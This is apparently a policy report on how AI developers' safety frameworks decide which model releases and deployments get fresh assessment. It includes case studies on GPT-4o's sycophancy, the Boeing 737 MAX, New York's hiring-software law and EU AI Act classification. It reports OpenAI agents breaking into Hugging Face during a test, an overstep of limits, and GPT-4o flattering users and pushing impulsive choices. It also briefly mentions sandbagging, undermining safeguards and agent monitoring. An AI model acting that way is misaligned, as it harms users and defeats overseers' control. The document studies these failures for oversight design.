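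Critics have focused on a bigger change. Anthropic used to promise certain protections regardless of what its competitors did, and it no longer does. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* is more sympathetic. It says that honesty about constraints is better than commitments the company won't keep, and it welcomes the reports, but it notes that they still depend largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

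### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two thresholds of danger, "High" and "Critical", partly by novelty. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while one at the Critical threshold creates a new route with no ready precedent. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

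| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a person with basic training create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets |
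| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI also responds differently to the two thresholds. For a High model, its framework resembles a checklist, specifying security controls and, in biology and cybersecurity, protections against misuse. Its response to a Critical model is more like oversight of something new. In 2025, OpenAI had not yet written the standards for such a model and promised to halt further development until it had.

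As with Anthropic's weapons thresholds, though, OpenAI is judging whether the harm is new, not whether the deployment is.

OpenAI tests models regularly in only the three fields in the table, which it calls "tracked categories". A field qualifies if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Net new" means that people could not have done the same thing at the same scale or cost with the tools available in about 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, OpenAI can't dismiss a danger by arguing that last month's model was almost as dangerous.

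OpenAI sets thresholds only for harms it can measure, so some of the least understood risks get the least formal testing. It studies dangers it can't yet measure well as "research categories", which have no thresholds. These include a model's ability to act for long periods without direction, to underperform deliberately in tests, and to undermine the safeguards around it. OpenAI partly compensates by requiring extra safeguards if a model with one of these abilities also reaches High in a tracked category.

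### Which releases OpenAI tests

The framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model it plans to release
- any AI agent, including one that only its own staff use, that substantially advances what AI can do
- any significant change in how it offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if the change makes an earlier report unreliable
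- any small update that turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

Every OpenAI model in scope goes through "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests with warning levels set in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results. It can end the assessment if no score reaches its warning level, or order a "deep dive" if it wants more evidence. A deep dive might involve biologists in a laboratory or outside experts trying to misuse the model. The group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision.

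This makes the automated tests very important. A deep dive might reveal a danger they missed, but the group will often order one only when something already looks worrying. OpenAI sensibly plans periodic deep dives to check that the automated tests still work, though this would work better if some of them covered models that had looked safe.

In 2025, OpenAI also relaxed its treatment of modified models. If it fine-tunes or shrinks a model that was below the High threshold, the result normally needs no extra safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to think its abilities have grown significantly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company had stopped requiring tests of fine-tuned models without listing this among its changes. Most fine-tuning probably adds little to a model's catastrophic abilities, but a company that doesn't test a modified model has fewer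 ways to discover an unexpected improvement that would call for extra measures.

The word "frontier" also leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. In April 2025, the day before it published the framework, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, later said that GPT-4.1 introduced no new way of interacting with a model and was no more intelligent than o3, an OpenAI model that already had a system card.

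If o3 couldn't help someone make a weapon, GPT-4.1, a less intelligent model, probably couldn't either. That was a reasonable argument about catastrophic risk, but a much weaker one about ordinary mistakes. GPT-4.1 was aimed at software developers and could read about a million tokens at once, so businesses were likely to give it jobs that they hadn't given o3. They had to choose those jobs without the usual report on how the model failed, although OpenAI published some safety results a month after the release.

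### When nobody can rule out a threshold

Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability more easily than they can show that it lacks one. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single round of tests as the minimum a model can do, since users may find ways to get more from it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that possibility. Anthropic did the same for Claude Opus 4 on biological weapons risk.

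Requiring developers to rule out a threshold rewards better testing. If the threshold is 50% on a set of hacking exercises, a model that solves 44 out of 100 might really have a success rate anywhere from about 34% to 54%, so its developer can't rule out that it meets the threshold. If the model solves 440 out of 1,000, the range narrows to roughly 41% to 47%, and the developer can rule it out. A company that wants to avoid the stricter safeguards therefore has to pay for the larger test. But larger tests can't correct for exercises that are too easy or for a model that underperforms on purpose.

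OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes tests of Astra, the company's most capable model, which was still in development. After a few days of results, OpenAI decided on the evening of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it announced this the next day. Until then, it had rated its models no higher than High in that field.

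In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. The company also isolated Astra's test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet new security requirements. It began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent for risky actions, which alone added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work covered.

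On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that further tests had shown Astra to be the first OpenAI model to meet the Critical threshold. By then, OpenAI had been applying stricter controls to Astra for more than three weeks, and the result showed that they were needed. If the company had waited for proof, Astra would have run under the older controls during that time.

The same case shows the problem with leaving the hardest standard unwritten. The framework called for a halt until OpenAI had specified safeguards for a Critical model. But OpenAI wrote much of the standard in the weeks after the warning, while some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls. Those controls may be good choices, but OpenAI had to make them when it already had a valuable model waiting.

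### From GPT-6 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI published a full system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and then several more documents in less than three months. Together, they show that a version number is a poor guide to how a release was assessed.

| Date | Release | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Full system card |
| 7 October | Update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Separate safety document for the update |
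| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | Addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | One full system card for both |

An addendum can still involve a lot of testing. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers attempts to bypass GPT-6.1 Terra's safeguards, the model's answers about health, and whether it deceives users. By publishing this as an addendum, OpenAI ties the new model to one it had already assessed, much as a medical device manufacturer ties a new device to a predicate.

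OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a new assessment in all three tracked categories, even though the release could have looked like another small step. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both models in the card, Astra and Sol, as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra as High for self-improvement. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the "frontier model" and Sol as the one for everyday work. If OpenAI had assessed only Astra, it might have missed that Sol was also Critical for cybersecurity.

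Much of a full assessment may be routine. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a long commentary on the card, Mowshowitz (2026) skips many results because they look as expected, but accepts that OpenAI has to include them in case something goes wrong. Those results are good candidates for a fixed list of automated tests, which would leave experts more time for the results nobody can predict.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

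Google DeepMind considers both how much a model has changed and how close it is to being dangerous. Version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, calls for a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model to the public. Later versions of the model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. The company decides what is meaningful or material, so in practice the trigger resembles Anthropic's current one.

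Google DeepMind (2025) uses "early-warning evaluations" to judge how close a model is to a "critical capability level", at which it could cause severe harm without extra protection. These evaluations are meant to raise an alert before the model reaches that level. The fuller assessment involves identifying risks systematically, analysing the model's abilities in depth and deciding explicitly whether the risks are acceptable. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" in some fields.

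The early warnings make up for a weakness in any test of change, which is that the size of an improvement doesn't show whether a model has reached a critical level. Suppose that level corresponds to a score of 60%. A model that rises from 30% to 45% is still well short of it, while one that rises from 58% to 61% has crossed it. A developer that looked only at the size of the improvement would give the full assessment to the first model instead of the second.

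### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Microsoft has a review process based on how an AI system could be used. Under its Responsible AI Standard, employees must report a project to the company's Office of Responsible AI if a foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Specialists then examine the project and can require changes or advise against it. Microsoft's 2024 transparency report counted about 900 such cases since 2019, roughly a third of them in 2023.

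A developer can reach different decisions about the same technology depending on where it will be used. In 2019, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the company had refused to sell facial recognition to a Californian police force that wanted to scan the face of anyone its officers stopped. The software was likely to misidentify women and people from ethnic minorities more often, so the police would have mistakenly held more of them for questioning. Microsoft did agree to supply facial recognition to a prison, where it judged that the limited environment made the technology safer to use. A test of the software's general ability could not have shown this difference in risk between the two settings.

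Like the EU's list, Microsoft's three questions measure severity more than novelty, so employees would have to report the hundredth tool of a kind as well as the first. Reviewers can use the earlier cases to finish sooner. Microsoft has since renamed the programme "Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies", which suggests that it wants unfamiliar projects to get attention too.

The review also depends on Microsoft knowing about the project. Microsoft's own staff would have to report the imaginary hospital's prescription-renewal system if they built it, but the reviewers might never hear of it if the hospital built it with a model rented from Microsoft.

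### An old model in a new job

The four companies would treat the same change quite differently. Microsoft also has a framework for its most capable models, but the table covers only its review of uses.

| Change | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Microsoft's review of uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A much more capable model | Separate analysis | Full set of automated tests, perhaps a deep dive | Risk assessment | Only if a planned use is sensitive |
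| A slightly better model for the same work | Waits for the next Risk Report | Usually no extra safeguards | Probably no new assessment | Probably no new review |
| The developer lets an existing model send messages and buy things | Only if the risks grow significantly | New tests if the old reports no longer apply | Only if this counts as a meaningful new capability | Yes, if it could cause one of the listed harms |
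| A hospital lets last year's model renew prescriptions | No new assessment | No new assessment | No new assessment | Yes, if Microsoft builds the system |

The last row matters most to the hospital's patients. Three of the companies would do nothing under these frameworks, even if no hospital had ever tried such a deployment. Their reasons are defensible. A single test of whether a model can help with weapons protects the public from misuse by any of its millions of users, but a developer can't visit every hospital. A wrong prescription would also be far less severe than the harms covered by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Even the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements, covers only risks of severe harm. Developers rely on usage policies and ordinary product testing for smaller harms.

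Developers pay some attention to how a model is used when that affects catastrophic risk. Anthropic automatically gives a full assessment to models that do large-scale autonomous research. OpenAI would update its report to EU officials if new uses of a model, or new connections to OpenAI's own systems, materially increased the risk. Both companies can see these uses because they happen inside the company or involve its own products.

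A rule based on releases can miss risks from a developer's internal use of its models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test, according to a METR report published the following month. No customer was using the agents. OpenAI acknowledged in an August post that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or other internal use in which a model had tools. It now requires monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in which a model at least as capable as Sol can use tools. OpenAI also plans to revise its Preparedness Framework to better account for the environments in which its models operate.

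## How novel uses come to be treated as routine

The break-in at Hugging Face began in a test that OpenAI assumed it had contained. People often miss novelty because they rely on an assumption like this, which held for earlier deployments and which nobody had a reason to check again. A developer may assume that an update is small because the last few were. A manufacturer may put a new part into a product with a long safety record, or customers may find a new use for a product that hasn't changed. Sometimes the people classifying a deployment would also prefer not to know that it is novel.

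### A small update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, ChatGPT's main model was GPT-4o, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had been updating the model since May 2024 to adjust its personality and make it more helpful. The company expected the next update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance.

The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. AI researchers call this tendency to please the user "sycophancy". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains how the update got through its review.

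OpenAI trains a model by having it write answers, scoring them with several "reward signals", and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This update added a signal based on users clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, along with changes to the model's use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

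OpenAI reviewed the combined model in four ways before launch:

- Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. The results generally looked good.
- Safety tests looked mainly for harm that a malicious user could do, and also covered the model's answers about suicide and health.
- Staff who specialise in model behaviour spent time talking to it. Some felt that it was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly raised sycophancy.
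- A small number of users tried it in an "A/B test", which compares two versions of a product in ordinary use. They seemed to like it.

None of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the launch review did not yet include their work. Managers therefore had to weigh good test results against a few experts' unease. They relied on the test results, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

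The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch the model's flattery. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are also one of the measures it uses in A/B tests. A model that flatters people tends to get good ratings in both training and testing. A larger trial would only have measured more precisely how much users liked the model.

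OpenAI had treated the update as the latest in a familiar series and given it the usual checks, none of which measured what had changed. The imaginary hospital would make the same mistake if it used its checklist for letters to review message sorting. But classing the update as novel might not have been enough to catch the problem, because the A/B test was already a small first stage of the kind staged oversight requires. If reviewers had spent another month studying the same ratings, they would probably still have approved the update. The experts' vague discomfort was the best evidence OpenAI had, but it counted for too little in the company's process.

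OpenAI's experience suggests that the work that goes into an update is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour will change. A few adjustments to the scoring of answers took a team much less effort than building a new model, but the chatbot became noticeably different for users. One lesson OpenAI drew was that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Taken literally, that would mean giving every update a full review, which would take attention away from the releases that most need it.

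OpenAI published this account four days after the rollback began, and outsiders can't check most of it. Its most important claim, that the company overruled its own experts, is still fairly credible because a company has little reason to invent that.

### New software in an old aeroplane

The inquiries into Boeing's 737 MAX document in much more detail how a company treated something new as routine. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the first MAX model on 8 March 2017 with an "amended type certificate", which builds on the approval of an earlier aircraft. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), the MAX was the 12th derivative of the 737, an airliner in service since the 1960s.

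The MAX had larger engines, which could push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added flight-control software, MCAS, to push the nose back down by moving part of the tail. As Fierce Electronics reports in *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*, the software relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A false reading from that sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly while the aircraft was flying normally.

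At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing staff warned that emphasising the MCAS software as a new function could mean more certification work and more pilot training, according to minutes that congressional investigators later obtained. They proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. Boeing later let MCAS move the tail much further than the original design had allowed, and left it out of the pilots' manual.

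Boeing also assumed that pilots who had never heard of MCAS would deal with a failure correctly. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists faulty assumptions of this kind among five main factors the committee identified. The others were pressure to keep up with Airbus, a culture of concealment, Boeing's influence over its regulator, and "conflicted representation", which refers to Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised to do certification work for it.

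MCAS acted on false sensor readings on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the House committee blames Boeing's engineers and managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report.

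The case resembles AI deployments. People had learned a great deal about the 737 from fifty years of flights, but none of it covered MCAS. The aircraft still kept its familiar name and much of its earlier approval. Boeing also counted on pilots to catch the software's mistakes without good evidence that they could. The hospital would be making a similar assumption if it expected nurses to reach every badly ranked message in time.

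The FAA had rules for assessing what had changed since the previous aircraft model. But an overseer can ask what is new about a product and still miss it if the company answering saves money by describing new features as old.

Other parts of the analogy are weak. MCAS was a separate piece of software with a written specification, so an engineer could have worked out what would happen if the sensor failed. The GPT-4o update changed how the whole model behaved, so OpenAI could find out what the update did only by talking to the model about many different things.

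Air crashes are also hard to overlook, and independent investigators study each one. If a chatbot encourages someone to quit a job or stop taking a medicine, the person may be grateful at the time, and perhaps nobody will connect that conversation with thousands of similar ones. AI developers therefore can't count on learning from accidents the way the aviation industry does.

Developers have the advantage of being able to undo a change quickly. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, while US airlines had to wait 20 months to fly the MAX again. Quick reversal limits the damage from missed novelty when the harm is mild or builds up slowly, but it doesn't help someone who has already acted on bad advice.

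### Chatbots as confidants

Sycophancy mattered more because people used ChatGPT for personal advice as well as for tasks like spreadsheets. In its account of the April update, OpenAI admits that many people had started asking ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen less of even a year earlier. The company had not made this use a primary focus of its safety work.

Emotional support became a routine use of a general chatbot without anyone deciding that it was one. People gradually started talking to the model about their marriages and their fears. OpenAI's reviews began when it released something, so a gradual change in use did not trigger one. No supplier described the new purpose, and no customer signed a contract for it. Of the five elements of a deployment, the use, the setting and the scale could all change while the model and its permissions stayed the same.

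OpenAI had not planned around people in crisis using ChatGPT, and by the time anyone measured this use, it was very large. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These estimates don't show that ChatGPT made anyone worse, since many of these people would have been in distress anyway and some may have found the conversations helpful.

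Some encouraging evidence about AI therapy comes from a different kind of deployment. Researchers at Dartmouth College built a chatbot, Therabot, specifically to treat mental health problems, and in March 2025 they published a trial with 210 adults. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by about half on average, more than in a group waiting for the treatment. Clinicians and researchers monitored the conversations and could step in.

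The Dartmouth trial makes it more plausible that a general chatbot could help people with depression. It provides little evidence of how often one would do harm, though it could easily be cited as evidence that chatbots are safe for them. An ordinary ChatGPT user has a different model, no treatment plan and usually no clinician watching. To estimate the rate of harm, researchers would have to study the general chatbot in the conditions in which people really use it.

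OpenAI's safety tests already covered the model's answers to questions about suicide and health. Those tests are useful, but a lonely person may never ask such a question and instead return every evening for reassurance. Over weeks, a model can encourage that person to rely on it and nobody else, even if each of its replies is acceptable.

OpenAI was also better placed to notice than the hospital's suppliers would be, because people were having these conversations on its own product. After the rollback, OpenAI said that personal advice would become a more meaningful part of its safety work.

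### Employers who decide whether a law applies

OpenAI showed no obvious wish to avoid scrutiny when it made its mistakes with GPT-4o. New York City's law on hiring software offers evidence about what happens when the people who classify a system can save money by choosing one classification over the other.

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to software that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers who use such software must hire an independent auditor each year to check it for racial and gender bias, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the software. The city's rules cover software if an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

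Employers judge for themselves whether the law applies. Suppose an employer ranks applicants by combining a software score with a manager's rating and a written test. The law applies if the software counts for 40% and the other two count for 30% each. It probably doesn't apply if the weights are 33% for the software, 34% for the manager's rating and 33% for the test, although the software is the same and has nearly as much influence.

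For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit.

Nobody outside the companies can tell whether those numbers reflect widespread lawbreaking. If the students found no audit for an employer, the employer might not use hiring software, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover its software. It might also have commissioned an audit and kept it private, or published one where the students couldn't find it. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases like these, where a missing report doesn't show whether an employer broke the law.

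The researchers also wrote to employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Two of the other three supplied an audit, and the third said it avoided using such software for jobs in New York. Some of the 23 were surely right, and the definition is confusing enough that others could have made an honest mistake. But an employer that decided it was covered would have to pay an auditor and publish figures that rejected applicants could use in court. If it decided it was not covered, the law gave outsiders no formal way to challenge that decision.

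The same incentive seems to have affected which results the public could see. Auditors report an "impact ratio", which is the software's selection rate for one group divided by its rate for the most-selected group. If the software selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8.

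The software may have been that fair, but *Null Compliance* cites interviews in which auditors said that many hiring tools, if not most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. At the top rate of $1,500 a day, a year's fines for one violation would come to $547,500, which may be less than the cost of a discrimination case.

Selective publication can distort any test of novelty. If employers publish their good results and hide their bad ones, a use will look safer and better understood than it is. An honest overseer who reads everything available could then base a checklist on the most favorable tenth of the evidence.

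DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a state audit of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The New York State Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The city department responsible had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32.

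The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Job applicants often wouldn't have known to complain, because they can't know about software that an employer hasn't disclosed. The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better training and demonstrations of the software where appropriate.

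The state's auditors compared results only for employers that had published something, so their figures show how weak the city's checks were, but not how many other employers wrongly decided that the law didn't apply. The law also classifies software by how much it influences a decision, and much of the software was not new. The evidence is relevant to classifying by novelty mainly because a hospital or a supplier would have the same reason to choose the cheaper class.

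Public bodies have a milder version of the same problem. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes criticism of the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A spokesperson replied that the latest annual list had a record number of tools. The longer list is a good sign, but it doesn't show how many tools the agencies left out.

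### When people can't agree on a class

People with no reason to cheat also struggle to classify AI systems. Most of the evidence concerns the difficulty of applying the legal categories in the EU's AI Act, which sorts systems by how much harm they could do. It is therefore only indirect evidence of how well people would classify systems by novelty.

Staff at the German initiative appliedAI made the first sizeable attempt to classify AI systems under the AI Act while it was still a draft. Their *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) assessed 106 systems that businesses might use in departments such as marketing, accounting and personnel. They rated 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, found one system that the law might prohibit, and could not decide about the remaining 40%. The true share of high-risk systems could therefore have been anywhere from 18%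 to 58%.

Systems in some departments were much harder to classify than in others. Of 14 systems for marketing and sales, 13 were clearly low-risk, while seven of the ten for accounting and finance were unclear. Much of the doubt came from undefined words. For example, appliedAI's staff could not tell whether software that predicts when a machine will need repair is a "safety component" of that machine. European institutions told them that most of the unclear cases could turn out to be low-risk, but appliedAI expected companies in doubt to choose the high-risk class to be safe. If appliedAI was right, vague rules would have led companies to treat many low-risk systems as high-risk.

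The final law and later guidance settled some of these questions, but people still find the classification hard. In *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner tested an online questionnaire with 78 employees of a large international company, most of whom classified a real system from their own work. The researchers watched 11 of them, and the other 67 worked alone. Of those 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question of whether other EU product laws apply. Answering it can require detailed knowledge of any of 20 laws.

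Watching employees work revealed mistakes they would not have reported. When the questionnaire asked about prohibited practices, several misclassified the system because they considered how someone might misuse it instead of its intended purpose. Others could easily go wrong over the term "safety component", which an older EU law on machinery defines differently from the AI Act. An engineer who knows the older definition may apply it confidently and never notice the error.

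The employees said they valued having an expert to contact, but only 9% of those working alone clicked the button to see the expert's details. People may feel no need for help when they have misunderstood the question. Schnitzer and colleagues did not compare the employees' answers with correct ones, so they can explain how errors arise but not how often.

Experts don't always agree with each other either. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, asked five specialists in AI ethics to classify two open-source systems. All five called a tool for ranking job applicants high-risk. The other system outlines organs in medical scans and can predict facts about the patient's body. Three experts called it high-risk, one thought the law prohibited it, and one couldn't tell.

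The researchers chose the scanning tool because its classification was debatable, so experts would probably agree more often on randomly selected systems. But the five, none of whom was a lawyer, had already seen a high-risk classification from the researchers' software, which may have made their answers more alike.

Missing facts were at least as serious a problem as disagreement. The software looked for 44 facts that could affect a system's classification, and the public documents left 38 of them unknown for the hiring tool and 39 for the scanning tool. Many of those facts may not have mattered in these cases. But someone classifying a system from the developer's documents alone will often have to guess how people use it, and old documents are especially likely to leave out new uses.

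### What language models get wrong

Language models can classify systems much faster than experts can, and researchers have begun to measure the models' errors. In the *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), a model-based system sorted written scenarios into the AI Act's risk levels. It recognised 88% of the high-risk scenarios, and 82% of the scenarios it labelled high-risk were labelled correctly.

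It had more trouble separating the two lowest levels, where its answer could change with the keywords. Suppliers choose the keywords in their product descriptions, so a company that wanted a lower classification could try several descriptions of the same product until one worked, and it might do this without writing anything false.

A larger test gave a more flattering result. For *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, the appliedAI Institute for Europe collected descriptions of products from 628 German AI start-ups, mostly from their websites. Five language models voted on each product's risk class, and two people then reviewed the result. The researchers gave each company the highest risk class among its products. They could not classify 69 companies, usually because the public descriptions lacked important information. The others divided as follows, where "transparency duties" means requirements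 such as telling people they are talking to a machine.

| Final class after human review | Models voted high-risk | Models voted transparency duties | Models voted low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk (142 companies) | 142 | 0 | 0 |
| Transparency duties (147 companies) | 6 | 140 | 1 |
| Low-risk (270 companies) | 49 | 2 | 219 |

The models' vote matched the final class for 501 of the 559 companies (89.6%). They missed none of the high-risk companies but wrongly put 49 of the 270 low-risk ones (about 18%) in the high-risk class. An overseer who worries mainly about missing something dangerous would be happy with that pattern of errors.

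The perfect score deserves some suspicion, though. The reviewers saw the models' answer before giving their own, and if both accepted it, it became the final class. Whenever the models overlooked a high-risk product and the reviewers agreed with them, the miss counts as a correct answer in the table. The researchers had also rewritten the models' instructions after the models misclassified certain kinds of product, which would improve the score on these companies more than on new ones.

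Leaving out the 69 unclear companies also raises the models' score. If those companies count as failures, the models reached an accepted answer for about 80% of the 628 companies. The unclear companies are also the most likely to have novel products, because a description that fits no existing category is harder to classify. For example, the researchers could not tell whether a battery-monitoring system performed a safety function, because that depended on where customers installed it.

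The five models date from 2024 and early 2025, and today's models are much more capable. A better model might interpret the law more accurately, but it still wouldn't have information about where a customer had installed a battery monitor unless somebody provided it.

The institute classed about a quarter of the start-ups as high-risk, whereas the European Commission had expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to fall in that category. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the institute counted each company by its riskiest product. Still, regulators who planned for the lower figure could have less time for each case than they expected, and hurried officials are more likely to accept a supplier's description.

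### The rate nobody has measured

No study appears to give a general rate of missed novelty. Researchers have counted unclear cases, disagreements between experts and errors by language models, but these counts all concern legal categories based on harm. To measure missed novelty, researchers would need to investigate a random sample of deployments classed as routine, without relying on the original descriptions, and judge each one by the evidence available when it was classed.

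Even with full access, the errors would be hard to find. If 50 of 1,000 deployments were novel, a classifier that missed 12% of the novel ones and raised a false alarm for 18% of the others would send 44 novel deployments to staged oversight, along with 171 that didn't need it. The six it missed would be among the remaining 785, which would get the checklist. These percentages come from the two tests of language models, and a classifier looking for novelty could do better or worse.

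If an inspector then picked 100 of those 785 at random and investigated them thoroughly, the inspector would have about a 44% chance of finding none of the six. A 95% chance of finding at least one would require investigating about 310. The 171 false alarms would come to light without any inspection, because a supplier would complain about the delay in each case.

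## Choosing the cut-off, the default and who classifies

An overseer who adjusts the classification in response to complaints will tend to make it too lenient, since suppliers complain only about false alarms. It is safer to weigh the consequences of each kind of error and set the cut-off in advance.

### Deriving the cut-off

Doctors who are unsure of a diagnosis face a similar choice, because treating a healthy patient and leaving a sick one untreated both do harm. *The threshold model revisited* describes how Pauker and Kassirer found the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have the same expected value. Above that probability, the doctor should treat.

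The overseer's version of this model has four quantities:

- p is the chance that the deployment is novel.
- C is the extra cost of staged oversight compared with the checklist, including the benefits people lose by waiting.
- L is the expected loss if a novel deployment goes through the checklist.
- e is the share of that loss that staging would avert.

The overseer pays C whether or not the deployment turns out to be novel. Staging averts a loss of e × L, but only if the deployment is novel, so on average it averts p × e × L. It is worth its cost when

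p × e × L > C, which means p > C / (e × L)

Suppose C is $200,000, L is $10 million and e is 0.5. The cut-off is then 4%. If a deployment has a 10% chance of being novel, staging it averts $500,000 on average, well above the $200,000 cost. At a 2% chance, staging averts $100,000 on average, so the deployment should get the checklist.

A deployment that is very probably routine can therefore still belong in staged oversight. But the result depends on e as much as on L. If a small stage can't reveal the harm, e is close to zero, and staging may not be worthwhile even for a deployment that is certainly novel. The overseer would then have to control the harm another way, such as with tighter permissions.

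### A portfolio of 1,000 deployments

Overseers can't estimate p carefully for every deployment, so they will probably use a screen, such as a questionnaire, that flags some deployments for staged oversight and clears the rest for the checklist. Suppose an overseer has 1,000 deployments, of which 50 are novel, and can choose between two screens. The figures below are illustrative, and fractions of a deployment are averages.

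| | Lenient screen | Strict screen |
|---|---|---|
| Novel deployments caught | 40 of 50 (80%) | 47.5 of 50 (95%) |
| False alarms | 95 of 950 (10%) | 285 of 950 (30%) |
| Cost of staging | $27 million | $66.5 million |
| Avoidable loss from missed novelty | $50 million | $12.5 million |
| **Total** | **$77 million** | **$79 million** |
| **Total if L is $20 million** | **$127 million** | **$91.5 million** |

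Without a screen, the overseer could send everything to the checklist, which would cause $250 million in avoidable loss, or stage everything, which would cost $200 million. Using either screen is far better than both of these options.

When L is $10 million, the lenient screen is better by only $2 million. The strict screen would be better if L were $10.6 million, or if 53 of the deployments were novel instead of 50. Nobody knows either number that precisely, so the two screens are effectively tied. If L is $20 million, the strict screen is better by $35.5 million, and small errors in the estimates don't change which screen is better.

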